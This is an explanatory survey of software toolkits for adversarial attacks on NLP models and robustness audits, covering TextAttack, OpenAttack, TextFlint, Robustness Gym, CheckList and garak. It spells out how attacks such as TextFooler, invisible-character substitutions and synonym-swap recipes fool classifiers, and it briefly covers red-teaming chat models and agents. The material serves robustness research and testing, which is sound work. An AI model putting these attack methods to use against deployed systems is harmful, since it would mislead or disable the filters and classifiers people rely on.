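# Software toolkits for adversarial attacks and auditing of NLP models

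## Attacks on language models and the software that packages them

An adversarial attack on a natural language processing (NLP) model alters a text until the model gets it wrong, although a human reader would still give the same answer. Researchers have published many such attacks. Software toolkits collect them behind one interface so that other people can run them on their own models, compare the results with other models, and use the altered texts as training data. The first toolkits dealt mostly with classifiers, which assign a text one of a few labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review.

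An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model errs although the correct answer has not changed. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the toolkit of that name, gives the standard example, a sentence from a film review. A sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive, with a score of 99%. An attack called TextFooler replaced "perfect" with "spotless", and the classifier labelled the new sentence negative, with a score of 100%, although both sentences praise the actor equally.

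The last clause of that definition matters because, if the attack had replaced "perfect" with "dreadful", a negative label would have been correct and would have exposed no weakness. A change that preserves a text's meaning usually preserves the correct answer too, but not always. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label.

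Let F be the model and x a text that F classifies correctly. The attack searches for an altered text x′ that passes a test G(F, x′) and satisfies conditions C₁ … Cₙ. The test checks whether the model has failed in the desired way, and the conditions compare x′ with x. Some authors use "adversarial example" more broadly to include trick inputs written from scratch. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a page of TextAttack's documentation, uses "adversarial perturbation" only for changes to an existing, harmless input, which are what the classifier toolkits produce.

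### Why text is not like images

Research on adversarial attacks began with images. In 2013 researchers showed that a small, well-chosen change to an image could fool a neural network. In a later demonstration, faint noise made a classifier label a picture of a pig as an "airliner", though the altered picture looked the same to a human. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) note in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* that the change can be too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to record. Someone attacking an image classifier can therefore limit the size of the change and assume that the image still shows the same thing.

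A reader who compares the original and altered versions of a text will see the difference, because text consists of separate letters and words, with nothing halfway between "perfect" and "spotless". Attacks on text therefore need some substitute for invisibility, and the TextAttack documentation sorts them by which substitute they use. Some keep the text looking almost the same by changing a few characters in ways that could pass for typing errors, though a spellchecker can undo many of these changes. Others are meant to preserve the meaning, for example by replacing "perfect" with "spotless", and usually rely on a second language model to estimate whether it has survived. That estimate can be wrong, so for every successful attack somebody still has to check whether a reader would give both versions the same answer.

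Readers can see any change to a text, except for some changes to its character codes. Computers store characters as numeric codes, some of which display nothing, while others display a letter that looks identical to another (a Cyrillic "а" beside a Latin "a", for instance). *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) used such codes to attack language models. One hidden change per input significantly reduced the performance of vulnerable models of that time, and three broke most models outright. Commercial systems from Microsoft and Google were among those affected. The paper recommends cleaning the input before the model processes it, as conventional software does. TextAttack now offers a ready-made hidden-character attack, and garak, a scanner for chat models, includes a version too.

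### Access, aims and audits

The model under attack is called the target model or, in many papers, the victim model. How an attack proceeds depends on how much of the model the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker can inspect the model's internal parameters and use them to calculate which change to the input would raise the model's error most. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and read the predictions. Morris, Yoo and Qi (2020), in a design paper also titled *TextAttack*, make the same distinction, with a black-box attack needing only a model that takes a list of texts and returns predictions.

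Black-box access in this sense still gives the attacker a fair amount of information. A classifier normally returns a score for each label, so the attacker can see whether a change lowers the correct label's score even before the predicted label flips. This isn't possible when a product shows only the top label. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) also describes an indirect attack, in which the attacker queries the target model many times, trains a replica on its answers, and attacks the replica.

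Attackers also have different goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong label a higher score than every other label. The distinction disappears when there are only two labels, but it matters when there are more. For example, if a model that sorts news into four topics labels a sports story "world", an untargeted attack has succeeded, but an attack targeting "business" has failed. Attacks outside classification can have more unusual goals, such as changing every word of a translation or inserting a chosen keyword into it.

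An attack searches for failures of one model, while an audit reports failures systematically, across many kinds of input or weakness, so that others can judge the model. Auditing has a separate history. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) credits Sandvig and colleagues with proposing the term "algorithm audit" in 2014, in work on discrimination by internet platforms. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021) quotes a later definition by Raji and Buolamwini, in which the auditor collects and analyses the outcomes of "a fixed algorithm or defined model". Audits in this tradition aim for public accountability, and a single striking failure contributes little to that.

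Attacks can be part of an audit. In *garak*, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) set out to audit the security of a language model "in a structured way". Their scanner runs a collection of attacks, each of which tests for one kind of weakness, and groups the results by category. A developer who runs TextFooler until it turns up one embarrassing sentence has attacked the model but not audited it. Running it on a representative sample and publishing the failure rate for each type of text would be much closer to an audit.

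### Three measures

Failure rate has three standard definitions. Suppose a test set holds N texts, the model classifies C of them correctly before any attack, and the attack then flips S of those C to a wrong label. Attacks normally skip texts the model already misclassifies, because there is no correct prediction to change.

- Clean accuracy = C / N
- Attack success rate = S / C
- Accuracy under attack = (C − S) / N

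The third follows from the other two: accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the success rate.

If a model gets 900 of 1,000 texts right and an attack flips 720 of those predictions, the model's clean accuracy is 90% and the attack's success rate is 720 out of 900, or 80%. The model still gets 180 of the original 1,000 texts right, so its accuracy under attack is 18%. A weaker model that gets only 600 right and loses 420 of them also has 18% accuracy under attack, but the attack's success rate is 70%.

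| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 900 | 600 |
| Flipped by the attack | 720 | 420 |
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Attack success rate | 80% | 70% |
| Accuracy under attack | 18% | 18% |

Both models give the same number of correct answers after the attack, but the second has a lower attack success rate because it gave far fewer correct answers beforehand. Success rate alone can therefore make a weaker model look more robust, so a careful comparison reports clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and success rate.

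The TextAttack documentation reports a real run with similar proportions. DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words, targeted a film-review classifier that used an LSTM, an older, recurrent type of neural network. The classifier got 157 of 200 reviews right, and the attack flipped 128 of those, so clean accuracy was 78.5%, the attack's success rate was 81.5% and accuracy under attack was 14.5%. The successful attacks changed 15.5% of the words on average, or roughly three words in a review of about 19, and needed about 33 queries to the model per review, which an attacker could send in seconds.

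Papers use different denominators when they calculate an attack's success rate. Goyal and colleagues define it as the share of all generated adversarial samples that fool the model. If an attack on the first model in the table tried five altered versions of each of the 900 texts, and 720 of the 4,500 versions worked, each from a different text, that formula would give 16% where the usual one gives 80%. Success rates from two papers are therefore comparable only if both use the same denominator.

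A more basic limit is that every figure except clean accuracy depends on the attack as well as the model. This attack failed on 180 texts, but a better search might succeed on them. Conversely, if some of the 720 altered texts changed in meaning, the model was right to change its answer, and those cases were wrongly counted as model failures.

### Why the toolkits appeared

Attacks on text classifiers are older than research on attacking image classifiers. *TCAB* (2022), a benchmark of attacks on text classifiers, dates them to the spammers who began to slip past spam filters nearly twenty years earlier. Until about 2020, researchers lacked a way to compare one attack with another. When Morris, Lifland and colleagues introduced TextAttack, they wrote that each attack had its own code and that its inventors had usually tested it on their own data sample and target models. Comparing a new attack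 with an old one often meant rewriting the old one from its published description, which tended to leave out small details that affected the result.

The TextFooler paper reported that its attack succeeded more often than an earlier one that searched with a genetic algorithm, a method that recombines candidate texts. But TextFooler also had looser limits on which synonyms it could use. When Morris and colleagues held both attacks to the same conditions, the genetic algorithm was the more successful search.

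Image researchers had met the problem earlier and built CleverHans, a library of standard implementations of attacks on image classifiers. Papernot and colleagues argue that without a common implementation, nobody can tell whether a model that scores well against an attack is robust or the attack was poorly implemented. The same reasoning applies to text. They ask users to report the library's version along with their results, and they raise its main version number whenever a bug fix changes a benchmark score. The library is named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's body language. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, compares the horse to models that often get the right answer for the wrong reason.

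TextAttack was modeled on CleverHans and included 16 published attacks, each runnable with a single command. Other libraries followed, and these tools helped attackers as well as researchers. *TCAB* notes that plug-and-play frameworks have made classifiers much easier to attack, and that the risk has grown because so many classifiers now share the same pretrained models.

Papernot and colleagues write that a high score on their library's benchmark corresponds to a robust model. Goodfellow makes the narrower and safer claim that the model is robust "to the best known attacks". The difference matters for improving models, which TextAttack's developers call the ultimate goal of studying attacks. One way to improve a model is to train it on the adversarial examples that attacks produce. Goyal and colleagues conclude from their survey of defences that such training makes a model highly robust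 to one kind of attack but leaves it open to kinds it has not seen. If this is generally true, a developer who uses a toolkit for such training may only shift a model's weakness to other kinds of attack.

### From classifiers to chat models and agents

Since then, testing has shifted mainly to chat models, which write free text in answer to almost any request, and to agents, which are chat models connected to tools such as a web browser or a company's files. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this shift has made the whole subject harder, and most of their reasons directly concern the definitions above.

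A program can count a classifier's wrong labels, but testing a chat model requires deciding whether each reply is harmful. Testers usually leave that decision to another language model, called a judge. Judges make mistakes. Many implementations, for example, count any reply that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even when the reply is harmless. Attackers also face fewer limits than they did with classifiers. TextFooler had to stay close to the original review because the correct label depended on the review. Instructions for a weapon are unacceptable whatever the prompt, so the attacker may write any prompt. The automatic methods that worked on classifiers lose much of their advantage in such a large search space, and as of 2025 Rando and colleagues judged that people working by hand still found worse failures than the algorithms did.

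They add that companies often update their chat models without announcement, so a second tester may be examining a different system under the same name, rather than the "fixed algorithm or defined model" in the audit definition. Agents add another difficulty because their instructions come from several sources. Derczynski and colleagues cite an account in which an attack arises from a conflict between what the application's builder wants, what the user wants and what an external tool returns. On that account, testers must know what the builder intended before they can call an output a security failure.

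Predictive systems such as classifiers still dominate industrial use, according to a summary by the OECD (2026). The US standards institute NIST treats them separately from generative systems in the taxonomy of attacks it published in March 2025. Chat products also use classifiers. Rando and colleagues list external classifiers that screen a model's inputs or outputs among the common defences, and the older attacks could target these filters too.

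## Choosing a toolkit

The target model's task, the language it handles, and the tester's access to it rule out some toolkits. The choice among the rest depends on what the tester wants to find out. For example, searching for one change to a text that makes the model fail is a poor way to learn whether it does worse on short texts than on long ones.

### What the model does

The general libraries all support classifiers, including models for natural language inference, which classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. There are fewer options for other tasks. For machine translation, TextAttack includes Morpheus, which changes word endings to make the translation less like a reference translation, and Seq2Sick, which tries to change every word of the output.

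Some models label each word instead of the whole text, most commonly for named entity recognition, which marks the names of people, places and organisations. An attack on such a model must not change which words are names, because that would change the correct labels. Simoncini and Spanakis (2021) wrote SeqAttack for these models. Attacks on question answering models are similarly constrained, because the altered passage must still contain the answer. Boreshban and colleagues (2023) built RobustQA, a toolkit that adapts attacks on classifiers to question answering. TextFlint, a broader library, covers both tasks. Chat models mostly need other tools, such as garak, PyRIT and promptfoo.

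### How much of the model the tester can reach

Zeng, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *OpenAttack*, divide black-box attacks more finely than most papers do. Score-based attacks use the model's score for every label, decision-based attacks use only the predicted label, and blind attacks alter the text without querying the model. The researchers call white-box attacks "gradient-based".

"OpenAttack" reports results for all 15 attacks in the library of the same name, run on a BERT classifier that labelled 90.3% of a film-review test set correctly. The table gives five of these results, from the 2021 version of the paper. Similarity is a second model's estimate of how much of the original meaning each attack preserved, with a maximum of 1.

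| Attack | Reads from the model | Changes | Success rate | Similarity | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Scores | Words | 90% | 0.87 | 130.5 |
| HotFlip | Gradients | Words | 47% | 0.93 | 105.4 |
| SEA | Chosen label | Whole sentence | 12% | 0.90 | 2.0 |
| SCPN | Nothing | Whole sentence | 68% | 0.56 | 11.0 |
| VIPER | Nothing | Characters | 27% | 0.22 | 3.0 |

More access to the model did not mean more success here. HotFlip uses the model's internals but succeeded about half as often as TextFooler, which uses only its output scores. SCPN rewrites sentences without using the model at all and fooled it 68% of the time, but the low similarity suggests that many of its rewrites changed the meaning. VIPER's similarity is even lower, probably because it replaces letters with lookalikes that a person can read but the similarity model often cannot recognize. The attacks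 also have different limits on what they may change, so the figures compare whole attacks and are weak evidence about the value of access alone. A ranking obtained on a 2018 model also may not hold for chat models. Rando and colleagues argued that such automatic methods lose much of their advantage against them.

The tester's access to the model determines which attacks will run. TextFooler needs the model's scores, so if a product shows only its chosen label, the tester has to use a decision-based or blind attack. OpenAttack includes two of each. For a long time, TextAttack had weaker support for label-only models. QData's *Releases*, the version history kept by the University of Virginia group that develops TextAttack, lists an addition for "hard label" (label-only) classification in version 0.3.9. Many of TextAttack's ready-made recipes still use scores to choose which words to attack.

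### Which language it handles

An attack that swaps words needs to know where words begin and end, which is harder in Chinese than in English because written Chinese has no spaces between words. It also needs a source of synonyms and a way to estimate similarity, both in the right language. OpenAttack's developers gave its support for both English and Chinese as a reason to prefer it to TextAttack, which then supported only English. TextAttack now supports Chinese too. QData, the group that develops it, removed some faulty Chinese word-splitting code in version 0.3.8 and extended the attacks to Chinese in the next release. TextAttack's documentation now lists a QData paper on adapting English attacks to Chinese.

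For other languages, the tester has to supply the missing parts. In OpenAttack, these go into one module that splits text into words, reduces words to their dictionary forms and analyses grammar. TextAttack accepts the user's own word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. An attack can then look for substitutes in any language that has embeddings. With either toolkit, a fluent reader still has to check the results.

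### Four kinds of test

In *Robustness Gym*, Goel, Rajani and colleagues (2021) sort tests into four kinds: subpopulations, transformations, attacks and evaluation sets. They complained that most tools supported only one or two of these, so what a team looked for tended to depend on the tool it had already installed.

A subpopulation test measures a model's accuracy on one part of an existing test set, such as film reviews of under 50 words. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 reviews right, but only 70 of the 100 shortest. Its accuracy on those short reviews is 20 points below its overall accuracy of 90%. The test needs little computing power because it can reuse predictions the model has already made, and Goel and colleagues recommend it to anyone short of computing power. It doesn't show why the model does badly on short reviews, which might also be the most sarcastic ones, and it can only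 examine kinds of text that the test set contains. Results for small groups are also uncertain. With 100 short reviews, chance alone could move the 70% by about nine points either way. A tester who tries a hundred groups should also expect about five to look weak by chance at the usual 5% significance level.

In a **transformation** test, the tester applies the same rule to every text, such as replacing words with synonyms or adding typing errors, and compares accuracy before and after. Because each altered text is paired with its original, a drop in accuracy points to the change itself, provided the correct answer has stayed the same. The rule doesn't depend on the target model, so the test shows how the model handles that kind of noise on average but may miss the one substitution that would have fooled it.

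An attack looks for a substitution that makes the model fail. It usually tries changes, observes how the model responds and keeps the most damaging. A successful attack proves that the model fails on a text close to an ordinary one, which is what matters if somebody has a motive to find that failure, as a spammer does with a spam filter. It doesn't show how often ordinary users would run into such failures. Attacks are also slow. The slowest in OpenAttack took about 102 seconds per text in its developers' tests, so 1,000 texts would have taken more than 28 hours.

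**Evaluation sets** are separate collections of examples, either existing datasets or texts written for the purpose. They can test situations that no edit of the original data would produce, such as film reviews in the style of a newspaper columnist. One well-known set, HANS, contains pairs of sentences that share many words, but the second sentence does not always follow from the first. It helps identify inference models that have learnt to rely on shared words. Writing and labelling good examples takes a lot of human work. A published set also becomes less useful over time, because developers keep the models that score well on it and so gradually fit their work to it.

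The boundaries are not sharp. Goel and colleagues count adding "aaaabbbb" to the end of every review as an attack because it exploits a known weakness, although the edit is the same for every text. A transformation and an attack can also use the same synonym rule, but the attack adds a search that depends on the model.

They also match the tests to three aims. A team worried about security should run attacks. A team looking for bias can use evaluation sets written for that purpose where they exist, compare subpopulations that mention different groups, or change the group a text mentions. For generalisation, meaning performance on data unlike the training data, they suggest evaluation sets from other sources, along with subpopulations and paraphrases. They advise starting with large subpopulations and simple changes, then moving to narrower subpopulations and attacks once the model passes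 the easier tests. The team keeps the tests a model has passed to check whether the next version has got worse.

### CheckList's three types

CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2020, begins with a list of abilities that a model ought to have, such as understanding negation or ignoring irrelevant names. The tester then writes small tests for each ability, much as a programmer tests one function at a time. There are three types:

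- A *minimum functionality test* uses simple texts with known answers. A template with gaps for a negation and a positive verb can produce "I didn't love the food" and hundreds of similar sentences, all of which a sentiment classifier should label negative.
- An *invariance test* changes something that should not matter, such as the city named in a complaint about an airline, and expects the same prediction.
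- A *directional expectation test* changes something that should matter. If the tester adds "I will never fly with you again" to the complaint, the model should not become more positive about it.

Invariance and directional tests compare two predictions, so they need no correct labels and a team can run them on raw customer messages. However, a model can be consistent and still perform badly. For example, a classifier that labels everything positive passes every invariance test, and only the minimum functionality tests would reveal the problem.

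Goel and colleagues list CheckList with the tools for evaluation sets because its users write examples from templates and can't run attacks with it. But two of its three types of test alter existing texts. TextAttack includes part of the method as an attack recipe, which expands or contracts phrases and changes names to see whether the model's prediction changes. A CheckList suite tests only the abilities its author thought of, so its failures are easy to interpret (for example, the model mishandles negation). An attack can find failures nobody expected, but the tester may then have to work out what went wrong.

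### What each library contains

TextAttack has the widest set of attacks on existing text. Its 2020 release had 16 attack recipes and 82 pretrained models, which covered all nine tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of tests of English. The pretrained models are useful even to someone with their own model, because if an attack behaves oddly on a familiar model, the installation is probably faulty. Morris and colleagues' current package page lists 21 recipes in its table, though its text still gives the old count of 16. One of the newer recipes, CLARE, can insert and merge words as well as replace them. None of the 21 rewrites whole sentences, which OpenAttack can do.

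The toolkit has three main commands. One attacks a model, another trains one, and the third produces altered copies of a dataset for training, which is known as data augmentation. The toolkit includes eight ready-made augmentation methods, one of which translates a text into another language and back. The user sets the share of words to change and the number of copies. Somebody should read the output, because augmentation can garble the text. In the page's own demonstration, a review that praises "a refreshingly different slice of asian cinema" becomes "a pleasantly several slice of asia cinema", still with a positive label.

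Version 0.3.10 added a similar function that rewords a prompt, sends each version to a language model and returns the replies. In the package page's example, the model labels a film review "positive" whichever synonym the function uses. The function is enough to check whether small changes in wording alter an answer, but it doesn't search for harmful replies or judge them.

OpenAttack's 15 attacks work at the level of characters, words and sentences. Zeng and colleagues argued that TextAttack's fixed structure did not suit attacks on whole sentences, so they gave each attack a freer structure and shared only common parts, such as synonym lists. OpenAttack measures attacks in more detail than TextAttack's original release did, reporting the success rate, share of words changed, similarity, fluency, grammatical errors, number of queries and running time. It can also run several attacks at once.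 Using two processes instead of one cut the slowest attack's time from about 102 seconds per text to 52. TextAttack has since added support for running attacks in parallel on several graphics processors.

*TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) emphasizes transformations. Its library has 20 general ones, such as keyboard errors and back-translation, and 60 for particular tasks. Users can chain them, for instance by inserting adverbs and then swapping named entities. The library also has 16 attack recipes, which run on TextAttack's code, and four ways to select subpopulations: by length, phrase, gender and how predictable the text is to a language model. The paper lists 12 supported tasks, but the PyPI page, *Unified Multilingual Robustness Evaluation Toolkit for Natural Language Processing*, lists 13 tasks and eight subpopulations, so users should check what their installed version contains.

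TextFlint produces a PDF or LaTeX report that groups a model's weaknesses under vocabulary, grammar and meaning. People rated the output of each transformation for plausibility and grammar, and the library uses these ratings to indicate how much confidence each result deserves. This is more helpful than a bare list of failures, though a transformation's average rating doesn't measure the quality of any particular sentence. Gui and colleagues also published 6,903 ready-made altered datasets, on which they tested 95 models and systems.

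Robustness Gym is more useful for organising tests than for creating new ones. It first computes and stores information about each text, such as its grammar or the people it mentions, so that later tests can reuse it. The user then builds "slices", sets of examples from any of the four kinds of test. A single instruction can select, for example, every sentence pair whose second sentence contains "her" or "she", or the 10% of pairs whose two sentences differ most in length. The user collects slices in a numbered "test bench", which records where each slice came from. Other teams can rerun the same bench on their own models.

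The library produces a standard report from a test bench. In the published example, the report shows that a BERT inference model does badly on texts with typing errors and predicts "contradiction" far more often. Goel and colleagues wanted such reporting to become routine. In September 2020 they examined all 3,301 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing language models, and found that only 197, or 6%, came with any evaluation results. In a three-hour trial with a team at Salesforce, they tested 172 subpopulations on a laptop without a graphics processor, which supports their claim that this kind of test needs little computing power.

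Dhole and colleagues (2021) built NL-Augmenter by inviting researchers to contribute transformations through a public repository. The published collection had 117 transformations and 23 filters, which select subsets of the data. Many contributors produce ideas that one laboratory would miss, such as changes specific to a dialect or profession. Quality varies with the contributor, so it makes sense to read a sample of a transformation's output before using it. NL-Augmenter generates altered text but does not search for a model's weak points.

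| | TextAttack | OpenAttack | TextFlint | Robustness Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Classification, inference, translation, summarisation | Classification, inference | 12 or 13, including named entities and reading comprehension | Classification, inference, entity linking, summarisation |
| Access needed | Scores for most recipes, gradients for a few | Gradients, scores, labels or none, depending on the attack | None to make transformations, scores for attacks | Stored predictions for subpopulations, repeated queries for attacks |
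| Languages | English, Chinese | English, Chinese | English, Chinese | English in its published examples |
| Training support | Commands for augmentation and adversarial training | Produces examples to add to the training data | Produces altered training data | Evaluation only |
| Reporting | Logs and summary tables | Results per text, with averages for quality and cost | Report by type of weakness | Report and shareable test bench |

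TextAttack is the natural first choice for attacking an English classifier. TextFlint suits users who need changes designed for one task, and OpenAttack suits those who need paraphrases or can see only the model's labels. For finding which kinds of text a model handles badly, the slices in Robustness Gym are more direct than any attack. These recommendations are based only on what the libraries contain, and some of them change when the libraries' age is considered.

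### Which libraries are still maintained

TextAttack version 0.3.11 came out in 2026, and the Python Package Index (PyPI) verified its signature on August 14. Maintenance has been irregular, however. The open-source project tracker ecosyste.ms shows no new code in the repository between July 25, 2024 and the start of April 2025, when 72 issues were open. The developers still describe the library as "alpha", and in version 0.3.10 they disabled some automatic tests while they dealt with a shortage of computing resources.

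The newest known version of OpenAttack, 2.1.1, probably dates from late 2021. The November 2024 copy of its PyPI page, *OpenAttack*, gives no release date, but the developers uploaded this version with Python 3.9.7 and other software from 2021. In September 2025, the repository tracker SourcePulse rated the project inactive on its page *OpenAttack by thunlp* and put the last code change two years earlier. A tracker's rating is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the lack of new releases.

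TextFlint's last release appears to be version 0.1.0, dated March 15, 2022 in *Textflint*, an entry in Safety CLI's database of software vulnerabilities. The entry still listed that version as the newest in November 2024. It gives the licence as version 2 of the GNU General Public License, which requires anyone who distributes software containing TextFlint to release that software's source code on the same terms. TextAttack's MIT licence has no such condition, which may matter more to a company than the number of transformations.

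The Robustness Gym paper describes certain slice builders, and an interactive tool for choosing what goes into a report, as planned features. Anyone who wants to use them should first check whether the code includes them.

### What an outdated library does to a result

An old library may fail to start because other software it depends on has changed. This delays users but doesn't mislead them. TextAttack needed a repair in version 0.3.5 after a change in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, broke the Universal Sentence Encoder. Several recipes, including TextFooler, use that encoder to check whether an altered text has kept its meaning. Users of an abandoned library have to make such repairs themselves. Substituting a different similarity model is a tempting repair, but it changes the published attack. A cutoff of 0.8 on one model's scale may be stricter or looser than 0.8 on another's,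 so the success rate can change even if the target model hasn't.

Errors that produce a plausible number do more harm. QData's version history contains several:

- Before version 0.2.15, TextAttack reported fewer queries per attack than it had made, so attacks looked cheaper than they were.
- Until the same release, the component that asks a language model for replacement words tried the least likely words first. Attacks that relied on it were probably weaker or less fluent than their inventors intended, and a model that resisted them could look more robust than it was.
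- Version 0.2.15 also changed the default settings of the TextBugger recipe, and version 0.3.7 changed a genetic-algorithm recipe to match the paper it came from.

Two teams can run TextAttack's "TextBugger" on the same model and get different success rates because one team installed the library earlier. Unlike CleverHans, TextAttack made the changes that cause this without raising its major version number, so users can't detect them from that number.

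TextFlint's attacks run on TextAttack's code, so TextAttack's errors and fixes carry over to them. If TextFlint's 2022 code works only with an old version of TextAttack, its users keep the old errors. If it works with a newer version, updating TextAttack may change their results even though TextFlint itself has not changed. A careful tester records the versions of all installed software, including dependencies, and reruns the old baseline whenever any of them changes. An attack success rate copied from a 2021 paper is a poor baseline for a 2026 run because software changes may explain part of any difference.

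Transformations stay useful longer than attacks. TextFlint's don't need access to the target model, so a tester can generate the altered texts once, check them and use the same file to test every later model, even after the library has stopped working. The 6,903 published datasets can be used this way. Saved adversarial examples are less useful because they were selected for their effect on one model. A new model that passes them may still fail when the attack is run again on that model.

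## Building an attack from its parts and running it

Most testers start with an attack recipe, a published attack with all its settings fixed. A recipe combines many separate choices, and changing one can shift the success rate by tens of percentage points. TextAttack builds each recipe from four components. Two of them, the goal function and the constraints, correspond to the test G and the conditions C₁ … Cₙ in the definition of an attack. The other two are a transformation, which proposes altered texts, and a search method, which decides which to try. Because the components are separate, a tester can replace one without rewriting the rest.

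### The four components

The goal function checks whether an altered text has made the model fail. It also scores the text so that the search can distinguish promising changes from useless ones. In an untargeted attack on a classifier, the score is 1 − F_y(x′), where F_y(x′) is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label y for the altered text x′. A targeted attack, which is useful for testing for one particular mistake, uses the probability of the chosen wrong label instead. Morris and colleagues also include input reduction, which removes as many words as possible without changing the predicted label. It can show that a model gives the same label to a meaningless fragment. For translation models, the goal can be to lower BLEU, a measure of how many words and phrases the output shares with a reference text.

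Transformations differ mainly in where the substitutes come from:

- Counter-fitted embeddings are word embeddings that researchers have adjusted to bring synonyms closer together and push antonyms apart. Ordinary embeddings often place "good" near "bad", because the two words occur in similar sentences. The attack takes a word's nearest neighbours as its substitutes.
- WordNet is a hand-built database of English words and their relationships. Its synonyms are genuine, but they may belong to a different sense of the word.
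- A masked language model such as BERT can fill a gap in a sentence. Its suggestions fit the surrounding words, but both "good" and "bad" fit the gap in "the film was ___".
- Character edits insert, delete, replace or swap letters, and they need no dictionary.

Constraints remove candidates that should not count. Those that need the least computation apply before the transformation produces any candidates. Almost every recipe forbids changing stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "and") or changing the same word twice. Other constraints compare the candidate with an earlier version of the text. It is quick to check the number of changed words, or whether a substitute has the same part of speech as the word it replaces. Comparing whole sentences with a sentence encoder (a neural network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers) is slower because the encoder has to process every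 candidate. How well any of these checks preserves meaning depends on its threshold.

The simplest search method is greedy search. It tries every substitute at every position, keeps the most damaging one and starts again from the altered text. Greedy search with word ranking is faster because it first estimates how much each word matters, then goes through the words once, from most to least important. Beam search keeps the best few texts after each round, so it can still find a successful attack when the most damaging first change doesn't lead to one. The number of texts it keeps is the beam width, and a width of one makes it the same as greedy search.

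Two other methods work with a population of altered texts. A genetic algorithm changes each text and recombines the more successful ones. Particle swarm optimisation (PSO) mixes each text with its own best version so far and the best version found across the population.

Users can also write their own components. One of TextAttack's tutorials combines a toy transformation called BananaWordSwap with the standard greedy search, an untargeted goal and the two usual constraints. A researcher can attack a translation model with TextFooler's method by replacing only the goal function.

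### TextFooler on one short sentence

TextAttack's end-to-end tutorial includes the log of a TextFooler run on film reviews. The classifier labelled one review, "consistently clever and suspenseful", positive with a score of 98%. The log gives only the first and last scores, so the intermediate scores are illustrative.

1. TextFooler submits the original review and records the positive score, 98%.
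2. It deletes each word in turn to see how far the score falls. Suppose that the score is 88% without "suspenseful", 93% without "consistently" and 95% without "clever". "Suspenseful" then comes first in the ranking and "clever" last. The attack may not change "and", which is a stopword.
3. It looks up the 50 nearest neighbours of "suspenseful" in the counter-fitted embeddings.
4. It discards the neighbours that fail a constraint. A substitute's embedding must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original word's, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction. Its part of speech must also match. In longer texts, a sentence encoder compares the 15 words around the change, and their similarity must be at least about 0.84.
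5. It submits one version of the review for each remaining substitute and keeps the one with the lowest positive score. Suppose that this is "enigmatic", at 70%.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 for "consistently". "Progressively" brings the positive score down to 48%, so the label flips to negative with a score of 52% and the attack stops.

The final text is "progressively clever and enigmatic". The label flipped before TextFooler tried replacing "clever". If it had gone through every word without flipping the label, the attack would have failed.

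The recipe's settings explain some of its stranger results. TextFooler skips the sentence encoder check for texts of fewer than 15 words, including this review. The part-of-speech rule allows a verb to replace a noun, which is probably how "full of surprises" became "full of stumped" in the same log. It also uses broad categories that don't distinguish between verb forms, so "the capacity to surprise" could become "the capacity to flabbergasted". In longer texts, the encoder compares each new version with the previous one instead of the original, so several small changes can add up to a large one without any step failing the check.

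### How the recipes differ

The table describes seven other recipes, with the settings that Morris and colleagues published in 2020. All seven also forbid changing stopwords or changing a word twice.

| Recipe | Goal | Transformation | Further constraints | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Wrong label, any or chosen | Character edits | At most 30 single-character edits | Greedy with word ranking |
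| BAE | Any wrong label | Up to 50 suggestions from BERT | Same part of speech, sentence similarity of at least 0.936 | Greedy with word ranking |
| PWWS | Any wrong label | WordNet synonyms | None | Greedy, ranking words by importance and best available swap |
| Alzantot | Any wrong label | Up to 8 embedding neighbours | At most 20% of words changed, embedding distance, fit with context according to a language model | Genetic, population of 60, up to 20 rounds |
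| PSO | Any wrong label | Substitutes from HowNet | None | Particle swarm |
| HotFlip | Any wrong label | Swaps chosen from the model's gradients | At most 2 words changed, embedding similarity of at least 0.8, same part of speech | Beam search, width 10 |
| Input reduction | Same label, fewest words | Word deletion | None | Greedy with word ranking |

PSO takes its substitutes from HowNet, which describes words by their smallest units of meaning. The attack replaces a word with one that shares such a unit and has the same part of speech. PWWS and PSO rely on their dictionaries to preserve meaning and don't check it further. DeepWordBug's limit of 30 edits excludes few changes to a short film review, because the attack makes only one small edit per word.

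The BAE and BERT-Attack recipes both take their substitutes from BERT and use a greedy search with word ranking, but their constraints are very different. BAE requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.936, while BERT-Attack requires only 0.2 and limits changes to 40% of the words.

The TextAttack documentation now lists 24 attack recipes, and the package page lists 21. The three extra recipes are for French, Spanish and Chinese, and they run only from Python code, not from the command line.

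### How many altered texts there are

Suppose that a text has N words and each word has M possible substitutes. The attack can leave each word alone or replace it in M ways, which gives M + 1 options per word and (M + 1)^N combinations. One of these is the original text, so the number of altered texts is

(M + 1)^N − 1.

A ten-word sentence with eight substitutes for each word has 9¹⁰ − 1, or 3,486,784,400, possible altered versions. At 100 queries a second, testing all of them would take more than a year. Constraints rule out many combinations, but usually far too few to make an exhaustive search possible.

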